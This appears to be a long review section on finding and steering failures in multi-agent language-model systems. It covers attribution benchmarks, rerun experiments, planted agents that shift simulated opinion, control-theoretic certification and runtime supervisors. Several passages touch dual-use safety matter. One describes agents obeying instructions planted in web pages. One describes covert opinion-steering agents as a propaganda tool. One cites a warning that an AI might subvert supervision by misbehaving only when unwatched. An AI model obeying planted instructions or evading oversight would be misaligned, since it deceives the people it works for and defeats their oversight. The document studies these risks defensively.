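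Some of the early scores were worse than they looked. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule can score well without reading anything if the labelled step tends to fall in the same place. Always blaming the last step would be right for 12 percent of the Magentic-One failures, which is higher than the best score of 2025. The 2026 scores are far higher than that, so the methods have improved, but on long runs even the best of them picks the wrong step more often than the right one.

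### Editing a message and running on

An engineer can test a suspicion by going back to a checkpoint, changing one message and letting the team continue. In the baseball run, the engineer could replace the orchestrator's vague request with an instruction to sort the table by walks and report the at bats in the first row.

Epperson and colleagues had eight more people try this with AGDebugger, each on one failed run. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. After half an hour, two of the eight had got their team of agents to the right answer. One had told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other had told them to sort a table before reading from it. Both had edited messages near the start of the conversation. Later edits often had no visible effect, perhaps because the agents had so much earlier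 text to work from.

The participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, so they found it useful. But two successes in eight is a modest result, especially since the researchers had given them a list of the errors in advance. Some participants also asked the web surfer to do things it could not, such as visiting three sites on one instruction.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system from Microsoft, automates this process. A model splits the failed run into attempts, each starting where the team of agents made a new plan. For each attempt, the model proposes which step went wrong and writes a corrected instruction or plan. The team then continues from that point three times with the correction in place. DoVer counts the suspicion as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It usually counts the suspicion as refuted if the agents carried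 out the correction in at least two continuations and still made little progress.

The edited attempts succeeded on 18 percent of tries at the Who&When tasks, 28 percent at easier GAIA questions and 49 percent at school mathematics problems attempted by a different team of agents. On the Who&When tasks, about 60 percent of the tests were inconclusive, mainly because the agents did not carry out the correction. Ma and colleagues could not use the logs published with the benchmark, because a list of messages is not enough to restore a team's state, so they ran the tasks again to collect new failures.

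The inconclusive tests revealed that the web surfer could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer solved three cases it had previously failed. This is the best evidence here for the engineers' view, because a better tool helps every later run that needs it, not just the one run that an edited message fixes. To turn an edit into a lasting improvement, somebody has to work out what it reveals about the system, change the system, and check that the change has not broken something else.

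### When a failure has several causes

The procedure assumes that a failed run can be traced to a single step. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the labels in Who&When and doubted 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the team had made several attempts at the task, and each could contain its own decisive error. In five, more than one agent was at fault. In one run, for example, the orchestrator told the web surfer to click on a control that did not exist, and the web surfer clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the doubtful ones, so low scores on the benchmark are partly due to the labels.

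The definition of a decisive error also has a gap. Suppose that, in the bus report, the researcher agent copies 31 percent instead of 13 and the writer agent later attaches the figure to the wrong year. Zhang and colleagues allow the actions after a correction to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". On that reading, correcting the researcher fixes the report, because the writer's mistake is corrected too. Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. If the writer makes the same mistake again, the report is still wrong, and correcting only the writer would not fix it either. Neither error is then decisive, even though each is enough to make the report wrong.

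Naagarajan and Streif used replay instead of human judgment to look for decisive steps. Their tasks were customer-service requests, mostly for a single agent, where success depends on the final state of a database. They searched each failed run for an action that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. The share ranged from 0 to 87 percent depending on the agent and the task, so the overall rate of 11 percent can't be generalized to other agents. They also cite a set of 143 traces in which human annotators had marked errors. Four in five of these traces contained more than one error, and the average was four.

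Engineers can reply that they don't need to find a single cause. If any of three edits would repair a run, they can pick the one that is easiest to make or most likely to help other runs. Ma and colleagues take this position and judge DoVer by the failures it repairs, not by how often it agrees with a label. This is a good answer for someone who wants a working system, but it helps less when the agents belong to different companies that need to settle who should pay for the damage.

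### Why one changed rerun proves little

If an engineer edits a message and the next run succeeds, the success may be due to the edit or to chance. Participants in the AGDebugger study often could not tell which.

Running three continuations instead of one reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a failed run would succeed 30 percent of the time if the team continued from the same checkpoint with no edit. A useless edit would then pass DoVer's test of at least two successes in three about 22 percent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). If the team would succeed only 10 percent of the time without an edit, a useless edit would pass about 3 percent of the time.

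Luck matters most for the mathematics problems. The agents had solved 2,186 of 2,400 at the first attempt, so a fair number of the 214 failures may have been bad luck, and the 49 percent success rate after editing probably overstates DoVer's effect. Luck is a weaker explanation on the tasks from Who&When, where the agents had failed 52 of 57. Ma and colleagues also compared DoVer with two methods that criticise and revise the answer at the end of a run. Neither rescued any of 26 failures, which suggests that it matters where in the run the correction is made. But neither method simply continued the run without an edit, which is the comparison needed to tell a good edit from a lucky run.

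The remedy is to repeat both versions. From the same checkpoint, the engineer continues the run many times with the edit and many times without it, and estimates

effect of the edit = P(success with the edit) − P(success without it)

with a confidence interval to show how much of the gap could be chance. If 3 of 20 unedited continuations succeed and 14 of 20 edited ones do, luck is a poor explanation. This also gives the idea of a cause a clear meaning when outcomes vary, because a step can now be partly responsible.

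Testing one edit to each of the 71 messages in the baseball run would take 2,840 continuations, at 40 per message. If an automated method first narrows the search to five suspect messages, the number falls to 200. Attribution that is right half the time is therefore still useful, provided that someone tests its suggestions.

### Traces too long to read

The six people who looked for errors had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 of them reading before they tried an edit. Their two runs had 71 and 90 messages. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages, and at that scale a person can read only what a program has selected.

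In 2025, automated attribution failed on long runs too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell to nearly zero once a log passed about 90 steps. Liao and colleagues report that EMFA remains fairly accurate at this in logs of up to 130 steps, which is still short by current standards, but they had only about ten logs of each length.

Automated analysis is more reliable over many runs than on a single run. All three methods from 2025 correctly identified the web surfer as the agent most often to blame in Magentic-One, although they were often wrong about individual failures. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which component to improve next. But the overall results will be misleading if the model doing the analysis tends to blame a certain kind of agent too often, because a consistent bias does not average out.

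The engineer also has to know that a run has failed. Naagarajan and Streif use the term "silent failure" for a run in which the agent stops early or gets something wrong, but produces no error message and ends with a polite message. They used a model from Mistral to judge whether runs in their customer-service tests had succeeded, and it labeled 99 percent of them failures. Its confidence in each verdict did not help distinguish real failures from successes.

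### What a model's internals might add

Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) as well as the trace. Naagarajan and Streif averaged an agent's activations over successful runs, then scored each new run by how far its most unusual step lay from that average. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 79 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Counting the steps alone gave 72 percent, so the activations added a modest improvement.

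In practice, most of the runs flagged by such an alarm would be good ones. If it flags 10 percent of good runs and 5 percent of all runs fail, only a quarter of the flagged runs will be failures. If 1 percent fail, the share drops to 6 percent. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the alarm to decide which runs people should review first.

Zheng and colleagues gave failed runs to seven small models to diagnose and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations at each step and score how likely that step is to be the decisive one. On the generated teams, the probes found the right step in 37 to 48 percent of runs, while the models' own answers found it in at most 24 percent. The researchers conclude that the models' activations contain information about the decisive step that their answers leave out. They also found that strengthening the link between the parts of a model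 that attend to the faulty step and the parts that produce the answer improved most of the models' answers.

The probes were trained on labelled failures and the models answering the question were not, so part of the gap may come from the probes learning where annotators tend to put the blame. The largest current models also do slightly better when asked directly than the small models do with probes. Probes on the large models might do better still, but testing this requires weights that their makers do not release.

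Neither experiment examined how a fault passes from one agent to another. Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, propose studying this with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. In their hypothetical example, two agents drift into agreeing to exclude a group of people from a forum. Researchers trace the agreement to a component in one agent that copies harmful words from the other's messages, then weaken that component. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments. The method would require access to the internals of every agent involved. A company that trains its own models has that access, but most of its customers do not, and neither does the operator of a site open to other people's agents.

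## The case for steering the odds instead of each run

Finding a fault takes a readable trace, a way to rerun the system and, ideally, a single cause. An operator who has none of these can still count how often runs fail and look for changes that make failure rarer. Medical researchers often work this way. A trial can show that a drug prevents heart attacks without revealing which patients it saved. Some engineers would improve groups of agents the same way, by running a system many times with and without a change and keeping the change if good outcomes became more common and harmful ones did not.

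### What the term means

"Probabilistic steering" has no settled meaning. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, use the phrase for adjusting a single model. They add a vector to the model's activations to push its answers towards or away from a trait, and draw the vector's strength at random from a bell curve that depends on the prompt. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Agentic AI*, use "probabilistic control" for deciding which agent gets a task. Their controller keeps a probability distribution over how useful each agent is, draws a random value from each distribution, and gives the task to the agent with the highest draw. This gives most of the work to agents with good records while still sometimes trying agents with short ones.

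A broader definition starts from outcomes. Let u be an intervention, meaning anything the operator can choose to change. For each u, the system has a probability distribution over outcomes, P(outcome | u). Probabilistic steering means choosing u so that

P(wanted outcome | u) ≥ a

P(harmful outcome | u) ≤ b

where the operator states a and b in advance. For the three agents that write a report on a city's buses, a might be a 75 percent chance that every figure is right, and b a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report includes someone's private data.

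Steering aims to raise the share of all runs that succeed, without guaranteeing the outcome of any particular run. An operator who steers will therefore accept a change that spoils some good runs if it rescues more bad ones. An engineer who edits a message in a failed run is instead trying to find out what would have made that run succeed. The two approaches overlap, since repairing a broken tool also changes the odds.

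The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) argues that safety requirements for agents should limit the probability of a violation, because a rule such as "never violate the policy" doesn't suit a system that behaves randomly. Only one of the studies it includes, *ProbGuard* (2025), takes this approach.

### The levers

Stephens and Salawu (2025), in *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies*, describe a run as a chain of actions, each with a probability that depends on the state before it:

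P(a₁, …, aₙ | c) = P(a₁ | s₀, c) × P(a₂ | s₁, c) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ₋₁, c)

Here c is the context the user supplies, the a's are actions and the s's are states. The designer tries to raise the probability of the actions that reach the goal. A trace is a single draw from this distribution, so it shows one possible run.

Suppose the researcher agent's notes for the bus report are correct in 70 percent of runs, and the writer turns correct notes into a correct report 86 percent of the time. Leaving the checker aside, about 60 percent of reports are correct. Telling the researcher to read every table twice might raise the share of runs with correct notes to 87 percent, and about 75 percent of reports would then be correct. Making the writer perfect instead would raise the share of correct reports only to 70 percent.

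When one agent passes work to another, the chain gains a link, which is the probability that the first agent writes a particular brief for the second. Stephens and Salawu treat these links as additional things the designer can adjust. They suggest, for example, that two agents could discuss a brief before either acts on it. Discussion takes time and computing, so they subtract a penalty for it from the probability the designer wants to maximise.

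Prompts are usually the easiest thing to change. An operator can also change what the agents are rewarded for, or the mix of models, so that the agents' errors are less alike. Cutting links between agents limits the spread of errors, but also of useful facts. Operators make most of these changes before a run starts, though a supervisor can also intervene during one, as the trained agent in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does.

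On an open site, where the operator cannot rewrite other people's agents, one remaining lever is to plant a few agents among them. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, worked out how many to plant in a simple mathematical model. The members of a network play a game with their neighbours in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the neighbour a benefit b. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the neighbour does, and players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. The planted agents, or bots, cooperate with cooperators and refuse everyone else. If every player has k neighbours and would not cooperate much without help, cooperation becomes the more common behaviour once the bots' share of the network exceeds

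(k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

In the simulated example, k was 4 and b was 3.5 times c, so the formula gives about 5 percent. Cooperation kept rising until bots made up 40 to 50 percent of the network. With more bots than that, it fell, because the bots stood between cooperators and stopped them from forming clusters. A few planted agents can therefore shift this model toward cooperation, but getting the most cooperation takes nearly as many bots as players. The bots follow a fixed rule and are not language models, and the formula assumes that earnings only slightly affect whom a player copies.

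### Steering a simulated population

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) planted agents that do run on language models. They simulated 50 rounds of online discussion among 200 agents, each imitating a real Reddit user's opinions, then repeated the simulation with 80 more agents that always argued against the majority. The table shows the percentage of the original 200 agents that ended up on the planted agents' side.

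| Topic | Side the planted agents took | Without planted agents | With planted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0 | 35.2 |
| Brexit | For | 8.0 | 29.5 |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5 | 20.0 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0 | 0.5 |

He and colleagues summarise the effect as a shift of 12.5 to 33.2 percentage points. That range excludes the results on feminism, where the planted agents moved some supporters to a neutral position but converted almost nobody.

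The researchers also varied one factor at a time on the topic of abortion. Planting 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but an effect appeared at 40 and grew at 80 and 160. This is one reason to doubt that groups always respond smoothly to such changes. When 80 planted agents posted every round, they had a large effect, but when they posted every eighth round, they had almost none. Opinion soon drifted back if the planted agents left after 10 rounds, but much of the shift lasted if they stayed for 30. Compassionate arguments moved more of the population than moral condemnation, which mainly affected agents with strong commitments.

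How many agents see a planted agent's posts may matter more than how many agents are planted. In a smaller population of 50, the researchers planted a single agent and varied how many of the others saw its posts. Opposition to abortion ended at 10.4 percent when nobody saw the posts, 23.4 percent when half the population did, and 42.9 percent when everyone did. A site's owner controls what its users see, so the owner may be able to steer them with very few planted agents.

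These experiments are weaker evidence for steering than they look. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of agents out of 200 (or 199, for capitalism), so each probably comes from a single run. Agents in the same run influence one another, and a second run might have ended differently.

They attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the consensus, which they describe as weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. This explanation is also doubtful, because without planted agents, 89.4 percent of the population ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5 percent in favour of feminism. By that measure, the consensus on capitalism was the stronger of the two, yet it was the one that broke. An operator would have had to try each topic to find out which opinions planted agents could change.

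He and colleagues present all this as a warning, because a propagandist could use the same methods. They group public health agencies with advertisers, since both would have to choose how many agents to deploy, when, and in what style. Either would be hard to catch, because each message looks ordinary and only the overall shift in opinion reveals a campaign. The paper cites a finding that people telling AI-written text from human writing are right 50 to 52 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

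This objection has little force when a company plants an agent among its own agents, because the company is changing the design of its own system and misleads nobody. On an open site, planted agents influence people and other people's agents without their knowledge. An operator who wants to steer such a site honestly would at least have to disclose the planted agents, which might weaken their effect. Several operators may also try to steer the same population at once, and He and colleagues expect the combined effect to be unpredictable.

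### Which outcomes are within reach

Before adjusting a control, an operator would like to know whether any setting of it can produce the wanted outcome. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses two ideas from control theory to test this without knowing how a system works inside. The reachable set contains every outcome that some allowed series of inputs can produce from a given starting point. The controllable set contains the outcomes that are reachable from every starting point. With a chatbot, the starting point might be the opening of a conversation, the inputs the user's later prompts, and the outcome the formality of the reply on a scale from 0 to 1.

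The researchers estimate the reachable set by Monte Carlo sampling, which means trying random inputs many times and recording the results. First they divide the possible outcomes into N bins. They then choose p, the smallest probability they care about, and δ, the risk they will accept of missing something. They take at least N samples, and at least

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The samples will then include every bin whose probability is at least p, with probability at least 1 − δ. A single sample misses such a bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula. Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" refers to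 outcomes rarer than p, which the method ignores. With ten bins, p at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, the method needs 528 samples.

To estimate the controllable set, the researchers repeat this from many starting points and keep only the outcomes they reached from every one. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) note in *Controllable AI* that a single adversarial starting point can leave this strict set empty. Cheng and colleagues therefore aim for outcomes reachable from most starting points, 90 percent in their tests. A full estimate takes dozens of starting points with hundreds of samples each, which can add up to tens of thousands of conversations.

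In one test, researchers asked three small language models for a story of a given formality and corrected the model over five turns. They could not get the full range of formality from any of the models without examples in the prompt, but with five examples they could get it from two of the three. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. Current frontier models would probably do much better, but the experiment shows that even an apparently simple instruction can fail to get the full range from a model.

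Cheng and colleagues tested only individual text models and image models. Their theorem assumes almost nothing about the system, so it would also cover a group of agents, but each sample would then be a whole run. It would also give an operator too little information for steering, because an outcome that occurs in 2 percent of runs and one that occurs in 90 percent both count as reachable, and an operator choosing between interventions needs to tell them apart.

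The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the operator sampled from. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to a new distribution of inputs or starting points, so if users start writing different prompts, the operator has to test again. Amo Alonso and Pavone, however, write that a certificate of this kind holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". The method is "distribution-free" in that it works for any distribution, but the operator still has to sample from the one the system will face.

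### What control theory can certify for groups

Control theory can so far certify very little about groups of language-model agents. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) surveyed the use of language models in control systems, including drone swarms, robot teams and cooperating vehicles, and found that researchers almost never certify the stability of the group as a whole. The only real safety guarantee they found for groups comes from a separate filter used in some drone swarms. A language model proposes where each drone should fly, and the filter, a conventional program, corrects any path that would cause a collision, so the guarantee does not depend on the model being right.

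Such a filter needs an exact definition of what is unsafe. Engineers can define a collision as two drones coming closer than a certain distance, but a misleading report is much harder to define exactly.

Without a filter, a proof of stability needs a limit on how large the disturbances can be. For example, an engineer can prove that an aircraft will stay stable in gusts up to a certain strength. With a language model, the disturbance is the model's own error. Du and Chan consider the lack of a reliable limit on that error to be the most important open problem in the field. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its stated confidence does not provide a reliable limit.

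Researchers have proved theorems about groups, but under conditions that real agents may not meet. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a network of agents with a simple model in which each agent's opinion is a mix of its starting opinion and what others currently think. If no agent ever departs from this rule by more than δ in one step, and none gives the others' opinions a weight above λ, then no agent's opinion strays from the model's prediction by more than

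δ / (1 − λ)

With δ at 0.02 and λ at 0.8, the bound is 0.1, which is a useful forecast. With λ at 0.98 it is 1, which rules out nothing if opinions run from 0 to 1. The theorem is therefore least informative about easily swayed agents, which operators have most reason to worry about.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) proves that agents choosing partners can form stable teams if their errors in judging a team's value stay below about 0.04. Real agents' errors were 0.15 to 0.22, so the paper uses a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) proves that the pattern of influence in a network of agents settles down if an agent's current prominence has only a limited effect on the attention it gets later. That condition may well fail on a site such as Moltbook, where a few posts draw most of the response.

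Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses an AI agent that runs a physical machine and can adjust its controller's settings or switch to another controller. The machine can remain stable if the agent does only one of these slowly enough, but become unstable if it does both. The paper's conditions for stability limit how fast the agent adapts, how often it switches and how long it takes to decide. The analysis covers one agent and its machine, and a group of agents would have many more such interactions.

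A guarantee about probabilities may be more realistic than one about every run. *ProbGuard* sorts an agent's possible situations into a small set of states and learns from traces of past runs how often each state leads to each of the others. During a run, it calculates the chance that the agent will stay out of unsafe states and raises an alert if that chance falls too low. Because the calculation depends on those traces, it will be least reliable for events that rarely or never occur in them.

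Risk estimates also go wrong when they treat failures as independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) avoids the assumption by calculating an upper limit on the risk that holds however the failures are related. This limit is safe to rely on, but it may be so far above the actual risk that enforcing it blocks a lot of harmless work.

Amo Alonso and Pavone leave certifying a full AI system to future work. They expect a model's interaction with the outside world to be the hardest part to govern, because a controller there can only send messages and observe the responses. It cannot read or change the state of whatever the model is dealing with. A person supervising agents on an open site has the same limits.

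### Measuring a change in the odds

Without a proof, operators have to rely on counting. Suppose that the bus-report agents get every figure right in 120 of 200 runs, or 60 percent. The operator tells the researcher agent to read every table twice, runs the system another 200 times, and gets 150 correct reports, or 75 percent. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on the difference, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is

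1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.09

The gain is 15 points, give or take 9, so the true gain probably lies between 6 and 24 points. Without reading any traces, the operator can be fairly sure that the instruction helps. With 20 runs of each version, the margin would have been 29 points and the gain could easily have been luck. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 runs of each version. For outcomes this common, steering is practical as long as runs are cheap.

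Operators can still mistake chance for a real effect. If they test 20 useless instructions separately, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear to give a significant improvement. They should therefore retest the best-performing instruction on fresh runs.

An average can also hide harm. Suppose that four-fifths of the tasks are easy, and a change raises success on them from 60 to 82 percent but lowers it on the hard tasks from 60 to 47 percent. Overall success still rises from 60 to 75 percent, but users with hard tasks are worse off. If hard tasks later make up a larger share of the total, the overall gain will shrink or disappear. The operator needs separate results for each kind of task, which takes more runs.

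### Disasters too rare to appear in tests

The main objection to relying on steering for safety is that counting disasters across runs is a poor way to estimate the rate of rare ones. An operator who sees no disasters in 200 independent runs still cannot rule out a disaster rate of nearly 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out rates above 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The formula in *GenCtrl* gives a similar figure, about 37,000 samples, for two bins ("safe" and "unsafe") with p at 1 in 10,000 and δ at 5 percent. If a single disaster occurs during testing, the operator needs about 47,000 runs in all to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

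Even that rate may be too high. A service that makes 1,000 runs a day would have a disaster every ten days on average. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs, and the operator would have to restart the count after any change to the model, the prompts or the tools that might affect the risk.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but test runs often aren't. Runs made on the same afternoon may use the same version of a web page, the same busy server or the same memory files. Correlation makes such runs less informative, just as it does with the judgments of similar agents. If runs come in batches of 20, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, each batch is equivalent to about 1.9 independent runs, and 200 runs are equivalent to roughly 19. The margin on the 15-point gain then grows from 9 points to 29, so the operator no longer has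 good evidence that the new instruction helped. The same adjustment is only a rough guide for rare events, but it suggests that 200 runs without a disaster would still be consistent with a disaster rate as high as about 15 percent.

Operators can reduce this problem by spreading their tests over different days, tasks and websites. At the same correlation, 200 runs split into 100 batches of two give as much information as 133 independent runs.

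No amount of ordinary testing will help much if the agents behave differently when they are likely to get away with it. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a system trying to subvert human supervision might act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will fail, so it would behave well in tests because the testers were watching.

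### Estimating the risk of rare events

Statisticians can estimate a rare risk by creating the dangerous condition on purpose and then correcting for how rarely it arises. Suppose the bus-report agents cause a disaster only when a web page contains instructions planted by an attacker. One run in 1,000 includes such a page, and the agents obey it one time in ten, so the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. An operator who watches 200 ordinary runs has a 98 percent chance of seeing no disasters, but 200 runs that all include such a page should produce about 20. The operator can then estimate the risk on such pages at 10 percent, give or take 4 percentage points, and divide by 1,000 to get the overall risk.

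This takes 200 runs instead of 30,000, but the operator has to know which condition is dangerous and how common it is. The estimate leaves out any other danger that nobody has thought of. The frequency may also change, since attackers who learn that the trick works will plant more pages.

A more ambitious method would estimate the risk without anyone knowing the trigger. In 2025, Wu and Hilton posed the problem of using a model and a formal description of its inputs to estimate the probability of a certain kind of output when that probability is too small for random sampling to detect. The AISI agenda lists this problem as open. A solution could let developers measure dangers that no test has triggered. AISI also asks whether a model contains enough information for researchers to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously.

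Any such method would be hard to apply to groups of agents, because it needs a formal description of the inputs. Most of what an agent in a group reads comes from other agents, shared files and websites, and nobody can write down the probability of every message it might receive. Those probabilities also depend on the intervention. For example, an instruction that makes the researcher agent more careful will change its notes, and therefore what the writer and the checker read.

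When an operator can define a disaster exactly, it is usually better to make it impossible than unlikely. For example, an operator who worries that the agents will publish customers' records can deny them access to the records, and then doesn't need to know how often they would have published them.

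## The case for a supervisor that intervenes during the run

Reducing the chance of failure in advance does not help a run that is already going wrong. The plan operators usually make at the start can go out of date as soon as an agent finds something unexpected, and the usual check at the end may catch a mistake only after the agents have spent hours building on it. Some researchers therefore want a supervisor, usually another agent, that watches the work and corrects it as it happens. *RIDAR* (2026), which describes such a supervisor for AI agents that do scientific research, points out that a finding made after the run can document a violation but cannot correct it.

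### Goal drift

The supervisor's main job is to catch goal drift, in which an agent puts a temporary subgoal ahead of the task as a whole. Each action can look reasonable by itself, so drift is harder to spot than an ordinary error. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues describe an agent that had to identify an actress and then use her name to answer a question. Its first search identified her, but the agent ran three more searches on the same film instead of moving on to the question.

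In a group, an agent can put its own role ahead of the task. In another of their examples, searchers deliver a good enough answer, but a verifier keeps rejecting it because its role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt. Each rejection sends the searchers back to work, and after enough rounds a run that had succeeded can fail. Telling the verifier to be less strict would let more wrong answers through in other runs. A supervisor that tracks the whole task could instead ask the verifier to reconsider in this one case.

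### How the steering agent works

Shen and colleagues built a steering agent from one small language model, Qwen3-8B, which they use for both a quick estimate and slower reasoning. When supervising a group, the steering agent acts only at the points where one agent hands work to another. It reads the task, the group's structure, the earlier handoffs, the new message with its sender and recipients, and any feedback it has already given on that message.

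The model first has to judge whether intervening at this point would strongly influence the final result. It doesn't write out an answer. The program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", and calculates a priority:

v = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The program then decides at random whether to intervene. The probability p of intervening depends on v and on a threshold τ that the operator sets:

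p / (1 − p) = [v / (1 − v)] ÷ [τ / (1 − τ)]

When v is 0.8, the program intervenes 80 percent of the time if τ is 0.5, 50 percent if τ is 0.8, and 31 percent if τ is 0.9. An operator can therefore make interventions rarer by raising τ, without retraining the model.

If the program triggers an intervention, the model reasons at length, then writes either a note to the recipients or a rejection that returns the work to its sender with feedback. In tests with a single worker, the quick estimate took about 0.3 seconds and the slower reasoning about 30. The model cannot leave the work alone at this stage, so every false alarm leads to an intervention.

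### Training by comparison

During training, the workers stay fixed and only the steering agent learns. The program returns to a point in an earlier run, and the steering agent writes four different interventions. The program then continues the run from that point twice with each intervention and twice without one, and scores the final answers.

Suppose continuations score 0.4 on average without an intervention, and 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with each of four interventions. The mean of the five scores is 0.46, so training makes the first intervention more likely and the other three less likely. The quick estimate is trained to rank moments higher when the interventions change the score more, measured by the average distance from the score without an intervention. Here that distance is (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.2)/4, or 0.175. Because distance ignores direction, a moment when every intervention lowers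 the score can rank as high as one when every intervention raises it. The quick estimate therefore only finds moments when intervening makes a difference, and the slower reasoning has to produce an intervention that helps.

Two continuations are far too few to show that any one intervention worked, but training averages over many. The paper's settings allow up to 60 continuations for each of 64 tasks at each of 300 training steps, or about 1.15 million. Running that many is feasible only because a small model finishes each task in about six turns.

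The comparisons with failed interventions seem essential. When Shen and colleagues trained a version only to imitate interventions that had improved the outcome, it did slightly worse than the untrained model.

### What the steering agent gained

The tests used seven sets of search questions and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the reference answer. A single worker running on the older Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.7 without supervision. The untrained steering agent raised that average by 1.84 points, and the trained one raised it by 6.66 while intervening only 0.93 times per task.

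The researchers also used the same kind of training to teach the same model either to write a plan at the start or to check the answer at the end. The planner added about 3.2 points and the checker about 2.2. This comparison is the most direct evidence for intervening during a run, because the three supervisors differed mainly in when they acted.

The group consisted of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer. The table shows the group's average scores separately for questions that require several facts and questions that require one.

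| Supervisor | Interventions per task | Agent turns per task | Several facts | One fact | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.2 | 35.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 |
| Untrained, a quarter of turns | 3.4 | 13.5 | 37.0 | 47.3 | 41.4 |
| Trained, a quarter of turns | 2.7 | 10.4 | 43.9 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| Untrained, every handoff | 10.2 | 24.1 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| Trained, every handoff | 6.0 | 11.9 | 46.3 | 49.8 | 47.8 |

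The untrained supervisor hurt the group's performance, and more frequent interventions hurt it more. The trained supervisor added 5.34 points when it intervened at every handoff, and 3.90 points with fewer than half as many interventions. All of this gain came from questions that require several facts. On two of the three sets of single-fact questions, the group did better without a supervisor, perhaps because a short task leaves little room for drift and an interruption can still go wrong.

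The supervisor's model was also stronger than the workers' model. With a single worker and the most frequent interventions, the gain rose to 17.11 points. The supervisor was instructed to be concrete, for example by naming the exact search to run, so at that frequency a stronger model was directing much of the search. Shen and colleagues do not report how well the supervisor's model does when it answers the questions itself, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from steering.

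The steering agent improved the scores of workers it had not trained with, adding 15.8 points for a Llama model, 12.0 for a Mistral model and 5.9 for Microsoft's Phi-4. It also raised accuracy from 16.8 to 23.8 percent on GAIA questions, which were harder than the ones it had trained on.

### When intervening does harm

A supervisor can predict failure accurately and still make an agent's results worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a single agent's run would fail. It rated a step from a failing run as riskier than a step from a successful run about 94 percent of the time. When it put the chance of failure above 60 percent, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of search questions, these interventions lowered the accuracy of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent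 to 38 percent or less. Agents running on two other models did no better with the interventions than without them, and usually did slightly worse.

The effect of a supervisor depends on how many bad runs it rescues and how many good ones it spoils:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The effect of intervening depends on the share of runs that fail without a supervisor (p), the share of those that it rescues (r), and the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils (d). Intervening raises the success rate only when p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot test with simulated household chores, p was 89 percent, r was 12 percent and d was 56 percent, which gives a threshold of 82 percent and a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, the success rate of an agent that failed only 40 percent of the time would fall by about 29 points.

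Better prediction would not have helped much. One of the agents answered 49 percent of tasks correctly when interrupted at random steps, 51 percent when interrupted equally often at steps the trained model chose, and 57 percent when not interrupted. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded without them. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect knowledge of which runs would fail would have added only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11, so an operator who can run tasks twice and tell which result is better may not need a supervisor.

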